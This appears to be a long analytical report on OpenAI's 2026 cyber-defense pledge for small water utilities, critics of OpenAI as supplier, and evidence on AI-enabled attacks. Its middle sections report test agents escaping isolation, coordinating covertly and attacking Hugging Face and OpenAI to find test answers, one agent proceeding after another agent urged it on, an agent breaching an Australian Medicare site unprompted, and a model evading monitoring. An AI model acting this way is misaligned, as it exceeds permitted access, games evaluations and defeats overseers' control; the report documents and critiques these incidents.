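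Disconnecting the controller would have stopped the attackers most reliably, but a small staff would then have to drive to pump stations spread over many miles instead of checking them from a desk. For utilities that keep remote access, CISA recommends going through a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the connection, and allowing only known computers to connect. The utility then has to buy, install and maintain the gateway, which also adds work for a small staff.

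Backups are the one area where reviewing code might have helped. A disconnected controller may already have an intruder's password on it, so CISA told operators to make sure they had a clean copy of its program. In an attack before the late-July wave, Iranian hackers left one organization's normal program working but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. Manufacturers' tools can reveal such changes by comparing the program with a good copy. Without one, an AI model might still help an engineer understand the program and spot instructions that don't belong.

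An undocumented modem is hardest for AI to deal with, because the utility can't upload the settings of a device it doesn't know about. A reporter who covers volunteer work with utilities told Scientific American that utilities often "don't know what they're running". A model might find a forgotten connection by comparing equipment lists with old invoices or a mobile carrier's bills, but somebody would still have to go to the pump station and look.

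On this evidence, the specialists are mostly right about July. The most effective protection was simple, and federal agencies had stressed it in a warning four days before the Minnesota attacks began. That was short notice, but the agencies had issued the first version of the warning in April and had already reported similar attacks on controllers in a campaign that began in November 2023. Utilities that left their controllers open had either missed the warnings or not acted on them, and a longer list of software flaws would not have solved either problem.

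But the July attacks make basic repairs look especially important because the attackers chose such easy targets. If utilities take their controllers off the open internet, attackers will have to look for flaws in gateways, VPNs and suppliers' systems, and it would become much more valuable for defenders to find those flaws first. But most of that code belongs to manufacturers, so the best way to protect small utilities might be to help the companies that supply them. The July attacks are also weak evidence of what banks and state agencies need, because those organizations rely more on ordinary software that they can patch.

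### What AI can do for a lone operator

AI can do some of the work that a small utility has nobody to do. Much of the federal advice calls for documents, such as lists of old equipment, records of who may connect to its systems and plans for running the plant by hand. DEF CON Franklin's volunteers have done similar work since late 2024, helping utilities map their networks, write plans for responding to attacks and put basic protections in place. A model can quickly draft such plans, explain an unfamiliar setting or turn a long federal alert into a checklist for one plant, which could save a lone employee days of work.

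The FBI and the EPA want utilities to practice manual operation and routinely test their backups and standby equipment. An AI model can write the instructions for a drill, but staff have to carry it out and check whether a valve nobody has turned for ten years still moves.

AI and people therefore partly complement each other. In testimony to a House science subcommittee in May, Nicole Tisdale (2026) recommended that Congress fund both AI tools for small utilities and a program of "circuit riders", experts who travel from one rural water system to the next. A circuit rider with a good model could probably check more plants in a week than one without. Giving a utility a good model but no visitor is less promising, because the utility may never act on what it finds.

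John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that "passive advisory memos and slow cyber hygiene methods just won't work anymore". He wants automated protection instead. Viakoo sells automation, but Gallagher has a point, since memos had not persuaded enough utilities to close their connections. Software that changes factory passwords automatically would have helped more in July than a model that looks for new flaws.

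OpenAI can also reply that its program includes hands-on help, and that teams it supported developed and checked patches after the July attacks while water systems kept running. OpenAI has not said what the teams patched. Patches to pump controllers would be strong evidence that repairs can go faster than the specialists expect, but patches to office computers or a website would reveal little about pumps.

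Better evidence may come from Vanderbilt University, which is working with the Water Watch Center, a new monitoring service for small utilities. Vanderbilt researchers plan to build "digital twins", or software copies, of a few water and wastewater systems, then set attacking AI agents against defending ones. This would let them test automated defenses without risking anyone's water supply, according to HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks*. The tests would be closer to conditions in a plant than OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Linux. But they will mainly show how well AI detects and blocks attacks, because the software copies don't reproduce problems like old valves or a technician who is busy elsewhere.

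### The Water Watch Center

Unlike OpenAI, which offers credits, the Water Watch Center pays security companies to watch a utility's network. DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA) launched the center in August 2026, days after the first reports of the July attacks. It serves utilities that supply fewer than 10,000 customers or residents, a group that includes 91% of the country's community water systems.

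A utility that joins gets free managed detection and response, a service in which a company monitors the utility's network for signs of an attack. Franklin's volunteers help connect the utility, because Braun's team found that setup was one of the most expensive parts. If the monitoring software detects an attack or a weakness, the company alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. Five companies, including Rapid7 and Defendify, are taking part, and each works a little differently so that the organizers can compare their methods.

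The companies share what they learn about threats with the NRWA, which plans to pass it on to WaterISAC after removing details that identify utilities. Information from an attack on one town could therefore help protect others. Franklin chose companies that already had water utilities as customers, so their staff should need less time to learn how a plant works.

The main advantage for a small utility is that somebody else monitors its network. Its technician doesn't have to choose a model, write requests or sort through possible flaws. But somebody still has to respond to the alerts, and the utility with two employees would find that nearly as hard as responding to any others. Volunteers can help, although Franklin had recruited only about 450 by August and had worked mostly in seven states. Monitoring may also miss attacks like those of July. If a pump station connects to the internet through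 its own cellular modem, an attacker's traffic may never cross the network the company monitors.

Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) reported that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. Not all of these systems were receiving help. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) counted utilities that had "expressed interest" together with those already benefiting. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) gave a slightly lower number of contacts and reported that the first systems were under round-the-clock monitoring. Geller's *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (2026) described the service as already reaching all 26 states.

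Even if every utility that contacted the center joined, it would cover only about one in 450 eligible small community water systems. Braun wants to add tens of thousands of systems. The center started with money from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. In August it had enough to continue at its existing size, and Braun was waiting to hear about two much larger grants.

Braun thinks the federal government will eventually have to pay, and suggests that Congress increase the money it already gives the NRWA through the Farm Bill, the main US law on agriculture. That would spare the center from building a new funding system, but would not require any utility to take part. The NRWA and similar groups have fought federal cybersecurity rules, arguing that utilities would have to raise prices to comply, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*.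 New York and several other states have tried to meet this objection by combining rules with grants for the required equipment.

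## The case against OpenAI as the supplier of protection

Some critics object mainly to OpenAI being the supplier. OpenAI builds models that can hack, warns that criminals will soon have similar ones, and sells access to its own models as a defense. This gives it reasons to exaggerate the danger and to recommend its product over cheaper repairs. By late August 2026, critics could also point out that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

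### The arsonist comparison

John Gallagher of Viakoo, who wants automated repairs for industrial equipment, wrote that a developer releasing stronger models while warning of disaster within months looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) appears to have been the first to publish the remark, from an email, on 27 August. Alger's *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (2026) printed a longer version the next day.

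Gallagher was talking about the open letter, which came a week before OpenAI announced the $1 billion. The longer quote is milder than the famous line. Gallagher thought the letter's technical premise was sound and the need for action urgent, but suspected "self-serving PR" and an attempt to shift liability from AI developers to the organizations that hackers will attack.

The arsonist comparison works better as a point about incentives than about intent, since there is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. Chris Hughes of Noma Security (not the Vermont water operator of the same name) noted that many signatories earn more when businesses worry about hacking, though he still expects widespread AI-enabled attacks. The critics from Viakoo and Noma have a commercial interest too, since both companies sell security products.

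CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* quoted three other security specialists. Jake Williams of IANS Research saw a "very real conflict of interest" and accused the AI companies of changing their story from "we screwed up" to AI-powered break-ins being inevitable. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, wanted the signatories to put "substantial skin in the game" before asking taxpayers to buy more security products. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that make billions from security don't give free services to towns that can't afford them.

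OpenAI's pledge partly answers McFarlane and Strand, because it commits the company's own resources and is for organizations like those towns. But McFarlane also wanted proof, before public money went to AI, that someone had paid for basics such as taking controllers off the public internet and keeping backups, and OpenAI's credits don't pay for those basics.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that sells no security products, was harsher. In its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch accused the companies of asking for help with dangers they had helped create while lobbying against rules that would make the world safer. Branch wanted binding rules and independent oversight. In its October blueprint, OpenAI did ask governments to set security requirements for AI developers, though that doesn't show what its lobbyists say in private.

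These arguments are about OpenAI's motives and don't show whether a model can find an exposed pump controller. They are a good reason to check OpenAI's warnings against those from sources with less to gain, such as the Five Eyes governments, which made a similar forecast in June.

### How the Hugging Face breach happened

The July breach is the main reason the Reuters story in The Straits Times described the pledge as coming amid "AI safety scrutiny". The breach began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the exploit-building test, with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

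The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited flaws in the company's research systems to exchange messages and get online. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

OpenAI thinks one cause was that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Training had also rewarded some earlier attempts to cheat.

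Most agents already had the answer they needed. They had read online that the test would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the extra work didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI missed early signs. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Security staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

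The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

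Some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". Another recognized that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but continued after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

OpenAI normally checks the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but it hadn't done so in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called close attention to such records "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Under new rules, staff must pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

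OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", which is hard to reconcile with Williams's charge that it was excusing itself. But the company was less candid a week later, when it announced the pledge without mentioning the breach or Astra.

The breach is weak evidence of the risk in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI found that models in the same test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. This is less reassuring for organizations with Daybreak Red, whose models are designed to refuse fewer requests. However, OpenAI monitors those customers, a protection the July tests lacked.

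### Other incidents during tests

Two outside testers reported problems soon afterward, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed them on 4 August. Britain's AI Security Institute had found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise, including two that involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute says a possible cause is that it gave the models internet access without explaining how they could use it.

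Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had meant to keep its exercise offline, but a wrong setting connected it to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so an OpenAI model broke into that website.

This smaller incident may be more relevant to a water utility than the Hugging Face breach, because it resulted from a mistake in the customer's setup and required no sophisticated escape by the model. If professional testers can misconfigure an isolated environment, a technician at a small organization using an agent for the first time could do the same.

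OpenAI disclosed more incidents after the pledge. On 16 September it reported six, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it reported four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

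### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

This date comes from documents released in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier said it was 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

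The harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". But the cause is troubling because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, whereas the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test. A utility that gives an agent a routine job would want to know that it will stop when a system denies it access. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so its behavior doesn't directly show how a customer's agent would behave.

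OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but didn't email the government until 10 September. OpenAI pledged to help protect public services around the world at least three weeks after learning that its agent had broken into one, and before telling the Australian government.

The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. They didn't confirm the flaw until 15 September. Albanese told Altman directly that the company had taken "way too long" and that the form of the notification was unacceptable.

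The delay matters for the program because participants have to trust OpenAI to warn them promptly if one of its agents gets into their systems. The new disclosure process may help, but OpenAI introduced it only after the Medicare email.

### Astra's delay and launch

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

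OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety concerns, and then kept its largest planned training runs on hold. It expected the new security controls to add about 20% to the computing needed for some training. The delays and extra computing count against the view that OpenAI's warnings are only marketing.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, on the day of the pledge, even though the model sometimes tried to evade human monitoring.

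OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and admitted that this would also block some legitimate defensive work. That restriction weakens the comparison to Gallagher's arsonist, though it is easy to see why a critic would make it. The shared launch date is weak evidence about motive, since a company that believed its own warnings might also want to help defenders on the day it released a more dangerous model. Reuters pointed to a more ordinary motive for seeking good publicity, as OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

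### Depending on one company

A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak depends on OpenAI's prices, its models and its decisions about who may use them. Some individual users suddenly lost access in August.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported losing approved access without warning after more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply. The user then received a message that the account was ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Two other users reported similar problems, and one dated the loss to 19 August.

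OpenAI confirmed on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. "This was our error," it wrote. It invited affected users to reapply under its current rules but didn't guarantee they would regain access, and it doesn't allow appeals.

OpenAI has not said how many people lost access. The wording suggests it may have approved some of them by mistake, in which case removing them could have been right. But a legitimate user has no good way to show that their removal was wrong. The problem affected individuals, so it is more relevant to the open-source maintainers on OpenAI's priority list than to water utilities or banks. A utility could still reduce the risk by keeping its own records of every finding and making sure staff can do the essential checks without Daybreak.

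The security blog flyingpenguin argues for more independence and objects to the request in OpenAI's letter that governments expand access programs the AI companies themselves run. It recommends Wirken, free software that lets an organization switch between several companies' models or run one on its own computer, while keeping its own logs and login details. The blog promotes the tool, and a town with one technician might struggle to maintain it, but the idea is sound for a larger utility.

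Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows that an organization can respond to an intrusion without relying on OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models to contain and investigate the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch. However, Hugging Face is an AI company, and few water districts could do the same. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to restricted models as well, so the two approaches can be combined.

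### Giving OpenAI a map of the weak points

Daybreak approval doesn't stop OpenAI from keeping what customers upload, so the company could end up with network diagrams, firewall settings and details of unfixed flaws from hundreds of utilities. That collection would be far more valuable to a hacker than one utility's files. OpenAI told users of its older GPT-5.5-Cyber model to ask about data retention before they started, a step a busy technician could easily miss.

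The July breach raises some concern about how well OpenAI protects its own systems. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after this second attack began. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data, but outside attackers might have gone looking for that data.

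Customers can limit what they share. A utility could remove site names, upload one firewall's settings instead of a map of the whole network, and delete the files from its account afterward. Deleting them may not remove every copy OpenAI holds, so the utility should confirm what OpenAI keeps before uploading anything.

Another option is Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where customers have been able to use Blue and Red within their existing systems since August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). This may suit a bank that already keeps its data there, but it would be less useful to a small water district with no AWS account. Recipients may also be unable to spend their credits on AWS, because OpenAI's general rule is that credits work only for the service they came with.

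Both practical objections concern whether the program works, and they would apply even if OpenAI's motives were perfect.

### What OpenAI's defenders can reply

OpenAI is not the only AI company with this problem. Another laboratory's models accounted for 17 of the 19 events that Britain's AI Security Institute found, and Irregular reported related incidents involving other laboratories. Choosing one of OpenAI's main rivals would therefore not obviously be safer. But people who would rather spend the money on a technician or a new modem could still object, since neither is likely to pose the same risk.

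Open-weight models weaken the objection further. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, concludes that defenders should assume attackers will have very capable AI. If so, a utility gains little by refusing OpenAI's help on principle, because it will face the danger anyway. This argument supports defensive AI in general more than it supports OpenAI's, since defenders can download open-weight models too.

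Hugging Face's support is harder for critics to dismiss because it signed OpenAI's letter despite having suffered the most serious of the known breaches. Delangue also thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. The signature shows that Hugging Face still thought OpenAI worth working with, but not that a small utility should trust OpenAI with its network diagrams.

There is also a moral reply to the arsonist comparison. If a company's products add to a danger, that may be a reason for it to pay for protection. Branch's demand for accountability and McFarlane's demand for "skin in the game" both lend some support to this view. On this view, refusing OpenAI's money because the company helped create the risk would leave the cost with the towns and utilities that did nothing to cause it.

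But a duty to help doesn't give OpenAI the right to decide how to help. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint wants independent reviews before risky AI tests and a liability system that doesn't leave outside victims "carrying the risk". OpenAI could also give part of the $1 billion as cash, which a utility could spend on Daybreak, another supplier or a new modem.

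## Whether AI-enabled attacks have risen as predicted

OpenAI warned on 3 September that AI-enabled attacks would soon become "far more widespread and sophisticated" because AI models around the world were getting better. This forecast combines three claims: attacks will increase, they will become more advanced, and AI will be the cause. Each claim needs a separate test because the first could be right even if the others were wrong.

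By early December, government agencies in several countries had reported attacks that used AI. Disagreement remains over how large the rise is, whether it includes anything new, and how much of it would have happened anyway.

### The level of attacks before September

The incident team at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the 12 months to 31 August, three days before OpenAI's announcement. It gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). Most successful attacks relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen login details or tricking people.

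Other official counts give a different impression. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June that hostile states were linked to 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. At least 120 of those attacks cannot have been nationally significant by the agency's own rating. A later figure is therefore of little use for comparison unless it uses the same definition as the earlier one.

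The British forecasts were more specific than OpenAI's about attack methods and less urgent about timing. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, increasing the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026 Horne expected attackers to use AI against old technology on a large scale by 2028.

Attackers' use of AI was rarely measured directly before September. In a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 87% of security professionals said they were seeing more AI-driven threats, but such surveys measure impressions. In late August Axios mentioned an attack on US water systems with "an apparent AI-generated exploitation script". This was probably part of the campaign against Siemens controllers that federal agencies had warned about that month. The attack shows that some attackers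 were already using AI against the sector OpenAI wanted to help, but not how often.

### Reports of more attacks since September

Most of the later evidence concerns what agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. These programs connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools. A person chooses a target, and the model looks for internet-facing systems, tries to exploit a weakness, reads the response, and changes its approach if the attempt fails. The framework records what the model finds and can ask a person to step in. Security testers use such programs for authorized break-ins.

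The best-known framework, ARTEX, came out as free, open-source software in July 2026. Attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stopped hosting it on 8 October. Internet scans between June and late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. This is good evidence that the tool kept spreading, but it is not a count of attackers, since researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX.

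NCSC officials Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in their 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency gave no figure for the rise. Organizations in several sectors had told it about incidents. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects ranged from outages to intruders getting into systems.

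Three weeks earlier, Horne had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws coming to light. This is compatible with a rise in attacks since September, because attacks could have increased more slowly than the discovery of flaws. But the NCSC was already expecting a rise when it reported one, and it was starting two AI defense projects worth a combined £130 million. Its judgment deserves more weight than a security company's sales material, but a published count would be better evidence.

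American agencies have been similarly vague. At the start of December, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

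The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Its notice was titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The notice did not name the victims or announce any arrests.

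Switzerland, Italy and Germany also issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). This makes it less likely that one agency misread its own cases, but the alerts are not fully independent. For example, CISA wrote its alert with Canada's cyber agency, and many of these agencies share intelligence.

The few published numbers measure different things. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. CrowdStrike linked an October ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organizations to a group it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's figure counts targeted organizations, some of which may not have been breached.

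### Japan's surge in breach reports

Japan has published the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts reports from businesses that have leaked personal data. The table uses the figures for unauthorized access in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figure for April to August is the total minus the figures for the later months.

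| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. But between April and August it had already nearly doubled compared with the year before, so it was rising before OpenAI made its forecast.

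The October jump is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate the number of separate break-ins. Breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send email for other businesses, are surging in Japan, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026). One break-in at such a supplier produces fifty reports if fifty of its customers each report a leak.

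The reports also lag behind the attacks. A company may discover in October that someone broke in during August, and heavy news coverage may lead others to check their systems and find old breaches. The regulator's total of 260 million affected people is even less useful for measuring attacks, because it counts many people more than once and six incidents each affected more than 10 million.

AI's share of the surge is unclear. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's total counts unauthorized access by any method. The total also excludes financial and telecommunications companies, so it doesn't measure attacks on banks.

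### What the evidence covers for water and banking

CISA grouped critical infrastructure together in its alert and published no details of individual incidents, so it is unclear how many victims were water utilities or banks. The FBI warned that attackers were probing login systems, cloud accounts and web applications, and trying common passwords against many accounts.

Banks and state agencies have those weak points, and so do small water utilities, in their email and billing systems. But the July attackers went straight to exposed controllers. A rise in AI-assisted attacks on office systems would therefore not show that pumps and valves were in more danger, unless the office and control networks were connected.

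Outages are an even poorer measure of attacks. Skinner reported that federal agencies and Microsoft services had widespread disruptions in November, but officials blamed most of them on technical problems. According to Johnson, some of the disruption seems to have come from organizations rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

### How investigators work out that AI was involved

Investigators rarely see an attacker's screen, so they usually infer the use of AI from behavior. The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly discovered login details as signs of an AI agent. If an intruder rewrites and retries a failed login hundreds of times within minutes, a person could not be doing it by hand, but an ordinary automated script might be. Adapting sensibly to each new error is better evidence of a language model than speed alone.

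Some tools leave more specific traces. ARTEX may put its own name in the label that a program sends when it connects to a website, or create several account names within seconds. But attackers can change or fake these labels, and the FBI warns that some do. Someone could also add "artex" to an ordinary attack to mislead investigators. Internet addresses are weak evidence by themselves because cloud companies reassign them, so an address an attacker used in October could belong to a harmless business in December.

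The best evidence comes from attackers' computers. The FBI described scripts it knew of on attackers' servers, including some for testing logins and others for trying passwords. Records of requests to a model would be better evidence than scripts, because they would show which steps the attacker left to AI.

Investigators using these methods will miss an attacker who uses AI to plan a break-in and then carries it out by hand, and they may mistake a fast conventional script for AI. They may also find more AI use because they have started looking for it. The FBI published its ARTEX alert on 13 November, so some of the rise since September may come from better recognition.

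Some inferences are weaker still. Darktrace took long malicious emails as a sign of probable AI use, because a third of those it saw in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters. A thousand characters is only a few paragraphs, and people could write long scam emails before chatbots existed.

Greig wrote that CISA issued its alert amid reported cyber incidents at five federal departments, including Defense and Treasury. The fact that they happened in the same autumn is not enough to count them all as AI-enabled.

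Despite these problems, the first part of OpenAI's forecast looks right. Agencies in several countries have handled real cases, an attack tool has spread quickly, and one campaign reached more than 200 organizations. Whether attacks became *far* more widespread is much less certain, because the British and American agencies have not published counts and Japan's count does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

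### Faster attacks, mostly by old methods

The forecast about sophistication has been less accurate so far. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found no new weaknesses in the attacks it saw, and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability" that a typical attacker would lack. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. CISA likewise said the frameworks did not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they targeted.

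But speed and persistence help attackers. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described an attack on a health care organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database through a website. Hackers have used this type of flaw for decades, but this attacker had to know and do unusually little.

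AI-enabled attackers also quickly link several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control, according to the FBI. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quoted the bureau as saying that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required" for this. A skilled intruder could already do it, but had to spend time on each target. A model can try the same approach on hundreds of organizations, including towns that would never have been worth a skilled intruder's time.

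Whether this counts as "sophisticated" depends partly on the definition. There is little public evidence of a rise in attacks that use new techniques or succeed against well-defended targets. One possible exception is an October breach of the European Commission that reportedly involved ARTEX, but even a large institution can have an ordinary weak point. OpenAI has a better case if the word also covers attacks in which AI lets an unskilled person do what once required an expert. The company didn't say which meaning it intended, which makes its forecast harder to judge.

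The public evidence may also be skewed toward simple attacks. The NCSC says the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders notice them. An attack that quietly used a stronger model to exploit a flaw nobody else knew about would be less likely to appear in an agency's November figures. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

Tests show that more advanced attacks are becoming possible. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. This is a reason to take OpenAI's forecast seriously for 2027, but the result comes from a test, and criminals may not have those models.

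### Whether open-weight models are the cause

OpenAI's explanation for the coming attacks depends on attackers getting better models. In August, Brockman said some open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The autumn's attacks suggest that this lag matters less than OpenAI's argument implies, because many attackers do not seem to need a near-frontier model.

Loui said attackers were succeeding with older open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The safeguards on these models are easy to overcome, and an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and ask again. The framework around the model makes up for some of its weaknesses by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, though Loui did not say what share of them used open-weight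 models.

The timing fits this explanation. ARTEX appeared in July, attackers were using it by August, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. A new way of using existing models could have caused that rise even if the models themselves hadn't improved. But the timing isn't proof, because newer open-weight models came out over the same months and attackers could have adopted them along with ARTEX.

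Attackers can also get around the lag. The NCSC found that some pair the frameworks with illegal resellers, who sell access to AI companies' models without permission. These models may not be open-weight. The company can still block suspicious requests or close the accounts, so this is less dependable than downloading a model, but while it works the attacker is no further behind than the company's ordinary customers.

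The December test result is weak evidence of how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. To measure the lag, testers would give both kinds of model the same hacking tasks, tools and computing budget, and record how long after each restricted model an open-weight one reached the same score. The computing budget matters because a weaker model with many attempts might match a stronger one with few. Open-weight models could also be six months behind on a hard exercise but not behind at all on finding an exposed login page, which is closer to what most attackers need.

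This evidence supports OpenAI's April argument about mid-tier models. It also suggests that waiting is more dangerous than it seemed for a town with obvious weaknesses, and that approved defenders have less of a head start than one would expect from their better models.

The rise may have other causes. AI companies and security researchers have been finding flaws so quickly that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Horne. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave". Each published fix can help an attacker work out what was wrong with the older version, and many organizations are slow to install fixes. If attackers used fixes this way, defenders' use of AI would have contributed to attacks, even if some of the attackers used no AI.

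AI has very likely caused some of the increase, since a person could hardly have run some of these campaigns as fast by hand. Its share of the total is not yet known, and there is little evidence that the main reason was better open-weight models rather than better tools for using them.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful addition would be a monthly count of attempted and successful break-ins at a fixed group of organizations, such as 1,000 utilities, banks and local governments, using the same definitions before and after September. A rise in that count would be hard to blame on publicity or changes in reporting. The organizations would need to count a supplier's breach once, however many customers it affected. The NCSC's next annual figures should allow a rough comparison for Britain because they start on 1 September 2026, but they will not be complete until the end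 of August 2027.

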